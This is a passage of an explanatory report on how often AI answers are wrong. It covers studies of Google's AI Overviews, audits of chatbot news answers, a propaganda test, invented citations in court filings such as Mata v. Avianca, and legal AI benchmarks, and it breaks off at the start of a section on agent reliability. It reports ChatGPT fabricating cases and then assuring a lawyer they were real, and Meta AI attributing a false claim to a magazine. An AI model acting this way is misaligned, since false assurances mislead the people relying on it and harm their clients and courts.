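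*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how a program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of any overview and collected the passages it linked to. GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the cited passages. People checked a small sample of these verdicts by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, they found that HallOumi++ made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negatives.

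An overview counts as correct if it answers the question correctly, even if it adds something false about another matter. It counts as ungrounded if the cited sources leave any of its claims unsupported, even a true one. According to the Times, 37% of correct answers were ungrounded in October and 56% in February, so Google's answers had apparently become more accurate but harder to verify.

Those figures rest on only some of the 4,326 questions. Oumi could assess an overview only if one appeared and its program could find every cited passage, which left 1,609 questions for Gemini 3. Only 158 questions gave usable overviews in both rounds. For those 158, Webb reports that correct but ungrounded answers made up 37% and then 56% of all answers. Accuracy on the same questions was 89% and then 94%, so the ungrounded share of correct answers was about 42% in October and 60% in February. The rise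 is just as large on this measure, and is hard to attribute to chance even with 158 questions. The improvement in accuracy on these questions is less certain because it amounts to about eight answers.

The rise in accuracy from 85% to 91% is a useful gain for users who do not check the answers. By the break-even rule, unchecked use is worthwhile at a 15% error rate only if a wrong answer does less than about six times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 9%, the limit is about ten times. Users who do check may have gained much less, because if the linked page does not contain the claim, they have to search again to confirm it, which is the work the overview was meant to save.

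### When the link does not support the answer

More than half of correct answers were ungrounded, but how worrying that is depends heavily on how many claims an answer makes. Oumi found that the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims, and an average overview made about three. If each claim had an independent two-in-three chance of support, only about 30% of three-claim answers would have every claim supported. If Gemini 3 wrote longer answers than Gemini 2, part of the rise in the ungrounded share could come from length alone.

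In a larger study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found the same effect. They sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims from the overviews that appeared. Only 11% of the claims lacked support, a third of Oumi's rate. But the overviews averaged about 13 claims each, so just 42% of them had support for every claim.

The 11% also combines three kinds of failure. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed among themselves about 1.4%. Some of the missing support may be on social media and video pages, which the researchers did not collect. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Live data also caused false alarms. An overview might give the correct temperature from Google's weather feed,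 but the cited page would have changed by the time the researchers collected it.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result on 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The public version of Oumi's checker found support for 47% of the cited statements. Human coders disagreed with it on 19 of 100 sample statements, and in 16 of those they found support that the checker had missed. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of supported statements to about 57%, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%.

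| Study | Questions | Text checked | Claims without support | Overviews with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Short, difficult factual questions | Passages that the links point to | 33% | 39% (counting only correct ones) |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of cited pages | 11%, perhaps as low as 5% | 42% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | Cited pages | About 43% of cited statements | Not reported |

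Oumi's stricter test probably explains some of the gap between the first two rows. Oumi counts a claim as unsupported if it appears only outside the linked passages on the cited page, while Xu and colleagues count it as supported. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may draw on text outside those passages. The questions also differ, and support in the health study was somewhat lower for more complex questions.

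The health study also found almost no relationship between how well supported an overview's statements were and how accurate and complete it was. GPT-4.1 scored the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews with no citations scored 40% of the available points, and the rest scored 39%. This may be because Gemini composes much of the answer from memory and finds links afterwards, though the study could not test this. Whatever the cause, readers can't treat a link as a sign that a health answer is right.

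The same overviews scored well or badly depending on the criterion. Of those that the graders checked for general factual accuracy, 93% contained no incorrect information. Where physicians had named a specific wrong or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22% of overviews made at least one such claim. Across all the criteria, the overviews earned only 38% of the available points, and most of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions. Google's short format accounts for some of these, since OpenAI designed the criteria for longer chatbot replies. One overview also told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of the pages it cited gave that instruction.

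### Google's objections and the fifty million errors an hour

Google told The New York Times that the Oumi study had "serious holes". It objected, among other things, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. These usually make a system look worse than it is, because correct overviews get marked wrong. Google prefers a smaller set, about a quarter of the questions, whose answers it has checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. An accuracy of 91% means an error rate of 9%, so if the whole difference went in Google's favour, the error rate would fall by a third, to about 6%. The objection is weaker against the improvement between the two rounds, because both used the same answers.

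The company also argued that SimpleQA's questions are unlike what people search for. This is the better objection, since OpenAI chose the questions for their difficulty, while many real searches are much easier and some merely look for a particular website. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI intended the test for models without web access.

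Other questions are harder in ways that SimpleQA cannot capture, because its answers are not supposed to change. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a Daily Mail article about it. Oumi's test would exclude this question, because the answer had recently changed, and would also exclude requests for advice with no single correct answer. The 9% is therefore an estimate for difficult questions with stable answers. The true rate is probably lower for ordinary lookups and may be higher for recent news or complicated medical questions.

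Much of the coverage converted the error rate into a number of wrong answers. According to the Miami Herald reprint, Google processes more than 5 trillion searches a year and so provides "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. The calculation works only if every search produces an overview.

Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of their searches, which would reduce the total to about 7 million errors an hour. That share may be too low for Google as a whole, because just over half of their queries were about sport, where overviews were relatively rare. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of searches that began with a question word, such as "how" or "why", and if every Google search took that form, the total would be about 33 million errors an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of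 Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour, which implies that half of all searches produce an overview.

The error rate in these sums is at least as uncertain as the number of overviews. If 3% of overviews on ordinary searches were wrong, rather than 9%, and overviews appeared on 13.7% of those searches, the result would be about 2.3 million errors an hour. That is still a very large number of mistakes for one company to publish, and regulators have reason to care about the total. But the total doesn't help an individual user judge whether to believe a particular answer. A search engine with a thousandth of Google's traffic would produce far fewer errors even if a larger share of its answers were wrong.

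### What a "significant issue" in a news answer is

Broadcasters began testing chatbots on news questions because the chatbots were using their journalism. In December 2024 the BBC put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use BBC sources where possible. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists marked the answers in seven areas, including accuracy, attribution, impartiality and context, on a scale from "no issues" to "significant issues". The BBC reported in February 2025 that 51% of the answers had a significant issue, and DIGIT reported that 91% had at least some issue.

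The share with factual errors was much smaller, at 19% of the answers that cited BBC content, according to Tech.co's *Half of AI Answers About News Contain ‘Significant Issues’*. One answer stated that Nicola Sturgeon was still Scotland's first minister. Of the quotations the chatbots attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article cited.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then organised a much larger test with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries marked more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the same four assistants and found a significant issue in 45% of the answers. Many readers took this to mean that chatbots get the news wrong nearly half the time.

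The 45% includes every answer with a significant problem on at least one criterion, such as accuracy, sourcing, context, or the separation of opinion from fact. DW, the German international broadcaster, reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. At least 25% of all answers, more than half of those the journalists flagged, therefore had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem. An example would be a true statement with a missing or misleading source.

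Gemini had a large effect on the overall figure. Tech Brew (2025) reports significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's. These figures average 45%, or 34% without Gemini. Most of Gemini's failures concerned attribution. It credited a source wrongly or gave none in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

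A fifth of answers had major accuracy problems, which is still a high rate for news. Perplexity, for example, said that surrogacy was illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law does not regulate it. A false attribution can also damage a publisher, even if the statement is true. For serious inaccuracy, 20% is the better figure to quote, but it is the share of answers containing such a problem, not the share of statements that were false.

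A test that combines more criteria will nearly always produce a higher failure rate. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the research company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, while nearly 36% contained at least one factual error.

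### Whether news answers have improved

The BBC's own part of the EBU study allows a rough comparison over time. Significant issues fell from 51% of answers in the BBC's first test to 37% in the second, a few months later. This is better evidence of progress than the difference between the 51% and the EBU's 45%, because the EBU figure covers many other countries and languages. DW, for instance, found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its questions and accuracy problems in 29%. Even the fall to 37% may partly reflect changes in the test, since the first study marked answers on seven criteria and accounts of the second mention only five, which would give an answer fewer ways to fail.

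A repeated audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, appears to show the opposite trend. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news, and the share of answers that repeated the claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The Decoder notes that the chatbots' refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period.

Correct rebuttals must therefore have risen from about 51% to 65%. For every hundred questions, there were 31 fewer refusals, 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. This resembles the change from OpenAI's o1 to o3 on PersonQA, though here the method also changed. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had made chatbots answer more prompts and given them web access, which exposed them to propaganda sites. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the correct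 share fell from roughly 74% to 65%.

Single tests also miss variation from one day to the next. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers gave out-of-date figures as current, or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all four nations. In a few cases answers changed materially between days, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

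Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on six days out of seven. A large audit that asks each question once can still estimate the average error rate well, because daily variation averages out across hundreds of questions. But a user who asks one question once has a one in seven chance of getting a wrong answer. If errors on different days are independent, asking again on another day would produce a different, correct answer in six out of seven cases where the first was wrong. It would not reveal a mistake that came from the same outdated web page every time. Google's overviews also vary, and two identical searches seconds apart can produce one correct answer and one wrong one.

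In August 2026, Full Fact documented chatbots repeating false claims both before and after it published fact checks of those claims. In an earlier case, Grok identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

### Chatbots, summaries and plain search on propaganda

The figures so far don't show whether people would have been better informed without AI. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports a direct test of this, which the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. An example of the second kind was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

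The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time, and the rest of their answers were wrong or muddled. NPR found that chatbots left the story entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, said that if students got three-quarters right using a search engine, their teacher would be "ecstatic".

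The comparison used lenient standards for both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so it could pass because of one sound link that a hurried reader would never have clicked on. A chatbot avoided a complete failure if it raised some doubt, however late. When NewsGuard asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI repeated it and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Meta AI added a caution only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count answers like this as successful corrections.

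AI summaries on search pages did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links. They corrected most of the false stories but left more of them unchallenged than the links did. Google's summaries mostly gave corrections, Microsoft Bing's mostly did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. A person who switched from ordinary links to a chatbot would probably have been better informed about these stories, while one who relied on Bing's summaries would have been worse informed.

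Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the failed answers still offered useful context and links. The test used only 30 questions, all in English and about propaganda, so it can't show that chatbots beat search in general. NewsGuard found in a separate 2026 test that chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. In a Stanford HAI audit of six chatbots on same-day BBC news, the chatbots performed worse in Hindi and relied heavily on English-language sources across all six regions covered.

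Companies also respond to the particular questions that testers publish, as Google did with the glue. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Repeating NPR's 30 questions would probably show an improvement, but only new questions could show whether the systems had become better at handling propaganda.

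Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools err more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain exploited a lack of reliable sources by publishing a blog post that named him the winner of an invented hot-dog-eating contest. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating. An ordinary search would have found the same page, but left readers to notice that Germain had written it.

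How the sources in AI overviews compare with those people find through ordinary search also depends on which results people click. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. The overviews' sources had no advantage over the top link alone, scoring 0.74 to the link's 0.78. Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with the top five results for health questions and found that the overviews' sources did slightly worse on four of six measures of quality. An overview's sources might therefore be better than those people find by clicking far down the page, but worse than the first result or two.

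### What readers do with imperfect answers

Few readers do the checking that these studies recommend. Agnoli and colleagues cite Pew Research Center findings that people click on fewer links when a summary appears and rarely check the summary against its sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Overviews did not improve users' reported satisfaction, although Google said in 2024 that they made people more satisfied. These results suggest that many people accept the summary as an adequate substitute for the pages beneath it, even if they don't find it better.

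The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, which covered six countries, found that about half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them, and only about a third said they always or often clicked through to the sources. Which?, the British consumer organisation, surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025 and found that more than half used AI to search the web. Almost half of the AI users used ChatGPT, which came second from last in the organisation's own test of the answers, while Perplexity came first, so people evidently did not choose a tool mainly for its accuracy.

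Some of those answers could have cost users money. According to Which?, Copilot answered that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is delayed or cancelled, which is untrue. Users may know such mistakes happen and still find a quick answer worth having, particularly when little depends on it. That would be reasonable under the break-even rule, but they need to recognise the occasional question where a wrong answer would be expensive.

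Use of AI Overviews is weaker evidence of approval than use of a chatbot, which people choose to open. Google shows these summaries by default and offers no way to turn them off, so billions of people see them without having decided that they are accurate enough.

Ipsos surveyed UK adults for the BBC, which published the findings alongside the EBU study in October 2025. Just over a third said they trusted AI to summarise news accurately, rising to almost half of those under 35. Respondents blamed news providers as well as AI developers for errors in AI summaries, even when the AI system had introduced them. A chatbot that misquotes a correct BBC article can therefore make a reader more sceptical of the BBC without changing how much the reader uses the chatbot.

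## Invented citations in court filings

Invented citations in court filings are more visible than other chatbot errors, which usually leave no public trace. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and each citation includes the details needed to look the decision up. An opponent can therefore discover an invented citation in minutes, and the judge may then describe it in a published order. Courts recorded far more of these errors in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, although models improved a great deal over the same period.

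### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, recounted in a June 2023 sanctions order by Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata had sued the airline, claiming that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT. He had never used it before and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

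He first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy paused the deadline. ChatGPT described the treaty in general terms and gave the conclusion he wanted, but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT invented them.

Schwartz wrote the brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to practise in that court, signed it after reading it only for style, and they filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers sent excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. In one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a claim over one man's death became another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Another excerpt cited itself as a precedent. The clerk of the appeals court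 named on *Varghese* confirmed that the court had never issued that decision.

Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get, because it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it said that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. He admitted to the court on 25 May that ChatGPT had produced the cases. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions.

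Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them, and he wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April. Schwartz's search for *Varghese* correctly found no such case, but the check did not prevent the error because he trusted the chatbot more than the search.

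### From one case to more than two thousand

The story spread widely, and the software developer Simon Willison hoped at the time that it would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that hope naive when writing about a new database that already listed 116 cases from 12 countries.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for courts. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had invented, usually citations. It held 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 1,455 in May 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*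 that the total was 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

These totals exaggerate the speed of the rise, because Charlotin has been adding old decisions as well as new ones. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, sorted the American cases involving a lawyer by date and counted 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

The number may now be falling. Robert gives worldwide figures of 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. But recent quarters are always incomplete, because some decisions are added to the database late. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the new entries must be decisions from before October. It also now holds about 944 cases from before 2026, a third more than the 712 it held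 in December 2025. If the figure for the third quarter of 2026 also grew by a third, it would reach about 500 and the decline would disappear. Charlotin's explanation is plausible, but the size of the fall won't be clear for some months.

About two-thirds of the cases Vaquill found in October were American. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. Self-represented people seem to be heavily over-represented, since they brought only 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). The comparison is rough because the database also covers state courts and other kinds of case. In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee recorded his hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*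 (2026).

Most penalties have been modest. Vaquill found sums of money recorded in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums include the other side's legal costs as well as fines. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the cases. They have fined self-represented people much less often. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 such people fined in the United States, one of whom had to pay more than $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg that many of them also habitually brought vexatious lawsuits, so the fake citations were only one of the court's reasons.

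### What the database leaves out

An invented citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The database therefore omits fakes that a lawyer quietly withdrew before the judge ruled. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he says his American coverage is particularly strong because court information there is easier to get. The American share of the cases is therefore poor evidence that American lawyers are unusually careless. Social Science Space says the details of the collection method are not openly documented.

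Other features of the list make the problem look bigger. It includes warnings as well as punishments, and some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. News stories that describe the total as a number of sanctioned lawyers are wrong, since most American entries involve no lawyer and many involve no sanction.

The database also cannot show which product is the most dangerous. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that chatbots were the most common source of the errors, but 466 of the 587 American lawyer entries list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Vaquill found a named tool in 117 entries. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's lead could reflect how many people use it.

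The biggest gap is that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went to court without a problem, so the 2,334 cases can't be turned into an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

### Why cases can rise while models improve

The number of filings that reach a court with an invented authority is a product of three quantities:

AI-drafted filings × share containing an invented authority × share of those not checked before filing

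Better models reduce the share of AI-assisted filings that cite an invented authority, but the total number of such filings still rises if AI use grows faster than that share falls. The figures below are made up to show the effect.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted filings | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share containing an invented authority | 4% | 2% |
| Share of those not checked | 50% | 50% |
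| Filings that reach a court with an invented authority | 200 | 300 |

If use triples and the error rate halves, the number of cases rises by 50%. A newspaper could accurately report that rise in fake citations even though the risk from any one AI-drafted filing had fallen from 2% to 1% over the same year. If lawyers also checked less because they seldom found errors, and the unchecked share rose to 75%, the total would be 450 cases.

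A database total also depends on how many of the fakes judges and opponents catch. Suppose they caught a quarter in the earlier year and half in the later one, because they had read about *Mata* and knew what to look for. If the true number of cases rose by half, from 200 to 300, the recorded number would triple, from 50 to 150.

Good evidence shows that AI use in court filings has grown, but not exactly how much. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) examined complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, in Santa Clara County, California. It reports that the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. An ordinary AI detector was almost useless because it flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's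 database, where AI use was clear, and estimated what share of new complaints resembled those filings more than filings from before ChatGPT. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases.

The number of people suing without a lawyer has grown too. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases and found that the self-represented share had risen to 16.8% from a long-run average of 11%. The rise was concentrated in types of case where the documents follow a formula, as one would expect if chatbots were helping to write them. *The New Pro Se*, which looked at civil rights and some other federal cases, estimates that AI helped draft 13.9% of self-represented complaints that did not use a standard form. The AI-assisted complaints contained more citations than the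 rest, and so more chances for an invented one. They were also more likely to be dismissed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reads Shah and Levy's data more hopefully, as a hint that AI is helping people get to court without a lawyer.

Much less is known about how often people check AI output. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study which found that service workers neglected to check it mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Errors should get more attention in litigation than in most work, since the other side has every reason to look up each citation.

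Invented references became much more common in scientific papers after language models came into wide use, as they did in court filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. That is more than one in 755 of the 2025 references, since the 111 million also include earlier years. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of the hallucinated references.

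### How often legal tools get the law wrong

After *Mata*, many lawyers hoped that specialised products would solve the problem. These use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant legal documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the first preregistered evaluation of legal research tools, with a plan registered before it was run. They put about 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or if the source it cited did not support it.

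The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Few of these errors would have been invented cases like *Varghese*, since a tool can also cite a real case and misstate what it decided. Such mistakes are harder to catch because a lawyer who only checks that the case exists will miss them. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* explains that the error can arise either when the tool searches for sources or when it writes the answer.

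A per-question rate also understates the risk to a brief that draws on several answers. If each answer had an independent 17% chance of containing a hallucination, a brief built on five unchecked answers would have a 61% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

Those tests are more than two years old, and the systems have changed a great deal since. Newer tests set longer tasks. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark around client files. Harvey gives the system a fixed set of documents and asks for something a lawyer could review, such as a report on the contracts of a company up for sale. Experts wrote the marking criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* runs 120 of these tasks, and three AI judges mark the results. Work earns credit only if it meets every criterion and contains no material hallucination, meaning one that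 would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

| Model (maximum effort) | Score (%) | Criteria met (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8 | 94.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0 | 93.8 | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1 | 95.5 | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9 | 96.0 | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2 | 91.0 | 0.75 |

OpenAI's Astra for Law had the top score, 20.8%, and produced only about four material hallucinations across all 120 tasks. It lost nearly all its marks by missing at least one criterion in a task, which is easy to do when a task earns credit only if every criterion is met. If a task had 30 criteria and a model had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them only about 18% of the time.

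Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the table, but it made more than 50 times as many material hallucinations as Astra for Law. A law firm that looked only at the criteria would have picked the model most likely to give it false information.

These hallucination counts are not comparable with the 17% to 33%, because Artificial Analysis checks the work against the client's documents, while the Stanford researchers checked answers about the law. Artificial Analysis reported at launch that Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark's first version with 14.2%, but Fable 5.2's 7.2% is not comparable with that figure because the tasks and the marking have both changed.

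### What judges, bar associations and firms did

Castel punished the lawyers in *Mata* under an existing federal rule that requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. Much of the later guidance applies the same duty to AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and says that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Florida went further and changed its court rules to require filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

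Courts disagree about whether lawyers should have to certify how they used AI. Vaquill reports that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring this in all its cases and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a certification requirement in June 2026, but only on one firm it had sanctioned, for two years. It also fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months.

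Penalties still vary widely between courts. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* (2026) reports that a judge barred a Californian lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only scolded a lawyer for similar errors, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions. Several courts have followed Castel in tying the penalty to what lawyers did after someone questioned the citations. In the case with the $110,204 award, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported, which the judge called a cover-up.

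Rules and training have not stopped the errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee still filed a brief with invented quotations attributed to real cases. After someone pointed this out, he only deleted the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the cases. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

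Banning general chatbots would not have prevented all of these cases. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

Lawyers have kept using AI despite three years of embarrassing headlines. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry survey in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work. In a Law360 Pulse survey from the summer of 2026, 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between academic years, said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. That survey covered only students, and some lawyers may have held back because of the publicity. Some law schools have also restricted AI, and Berkeley now bars it from most coursework. Charlotin,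 who has probably read more court decisions on invented citations than anyone, has had to work around hallucinations in his own work, but he told Bloomberg Government that the gain in efficiency was worth the inconvenience.

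## AI agents: success rates and reliability

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a booking database. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next one, sometimes hundreds of times before it finishes. An early mistake can spoil every later step. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot can read it before filing, but an agent's user may have no chance to catch a mistake before the agent acts on it, and correcting the text afterwards doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already sent.

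### How errors build up over many steps

In the simplest model, an agent completes a task only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the agent completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and a 37% chance of completing 100. An error rate that would be excellent for single answers can therefore make an agent unreliable over many steps.

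The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of completing 69 steps rises from 50% to 71%, and the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task twice as long. Someone who only asks a chatbot single questions would hardly notice the difference.

The model doesn't account for agents repairing their mistakes. A program with a bug often crashes with an error message, which the agent can read before trying again. If an agent repaired four out of five of its mistakes, only 0.2% of its steps would leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of completing 69 steps would be 87%. Repair is harder when nothing signals the mistake, as when an agent books a flight for the wrong Friday.

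Errors also tend to recur on the same tasks, since an agent that misunderstands a task may well misunderstand it every time. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded on all six attempts for fewer than 2% of the tasks.

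This pattern is better for a user than failures spread randomly across tasks would be, because a firm that learned which tasks the agent always completes could hand those over and keep the rest. Retrying would help only with the third of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

### Measuring reliability separately from success

An agent that always fails the same half of its tasks has the same average success rate as one that fails any task half the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the difference. The Princeton University team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which must browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. In tau-bench, the agent serves simulated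 airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was of having succeeded. They grouped their measures into four dimensions:

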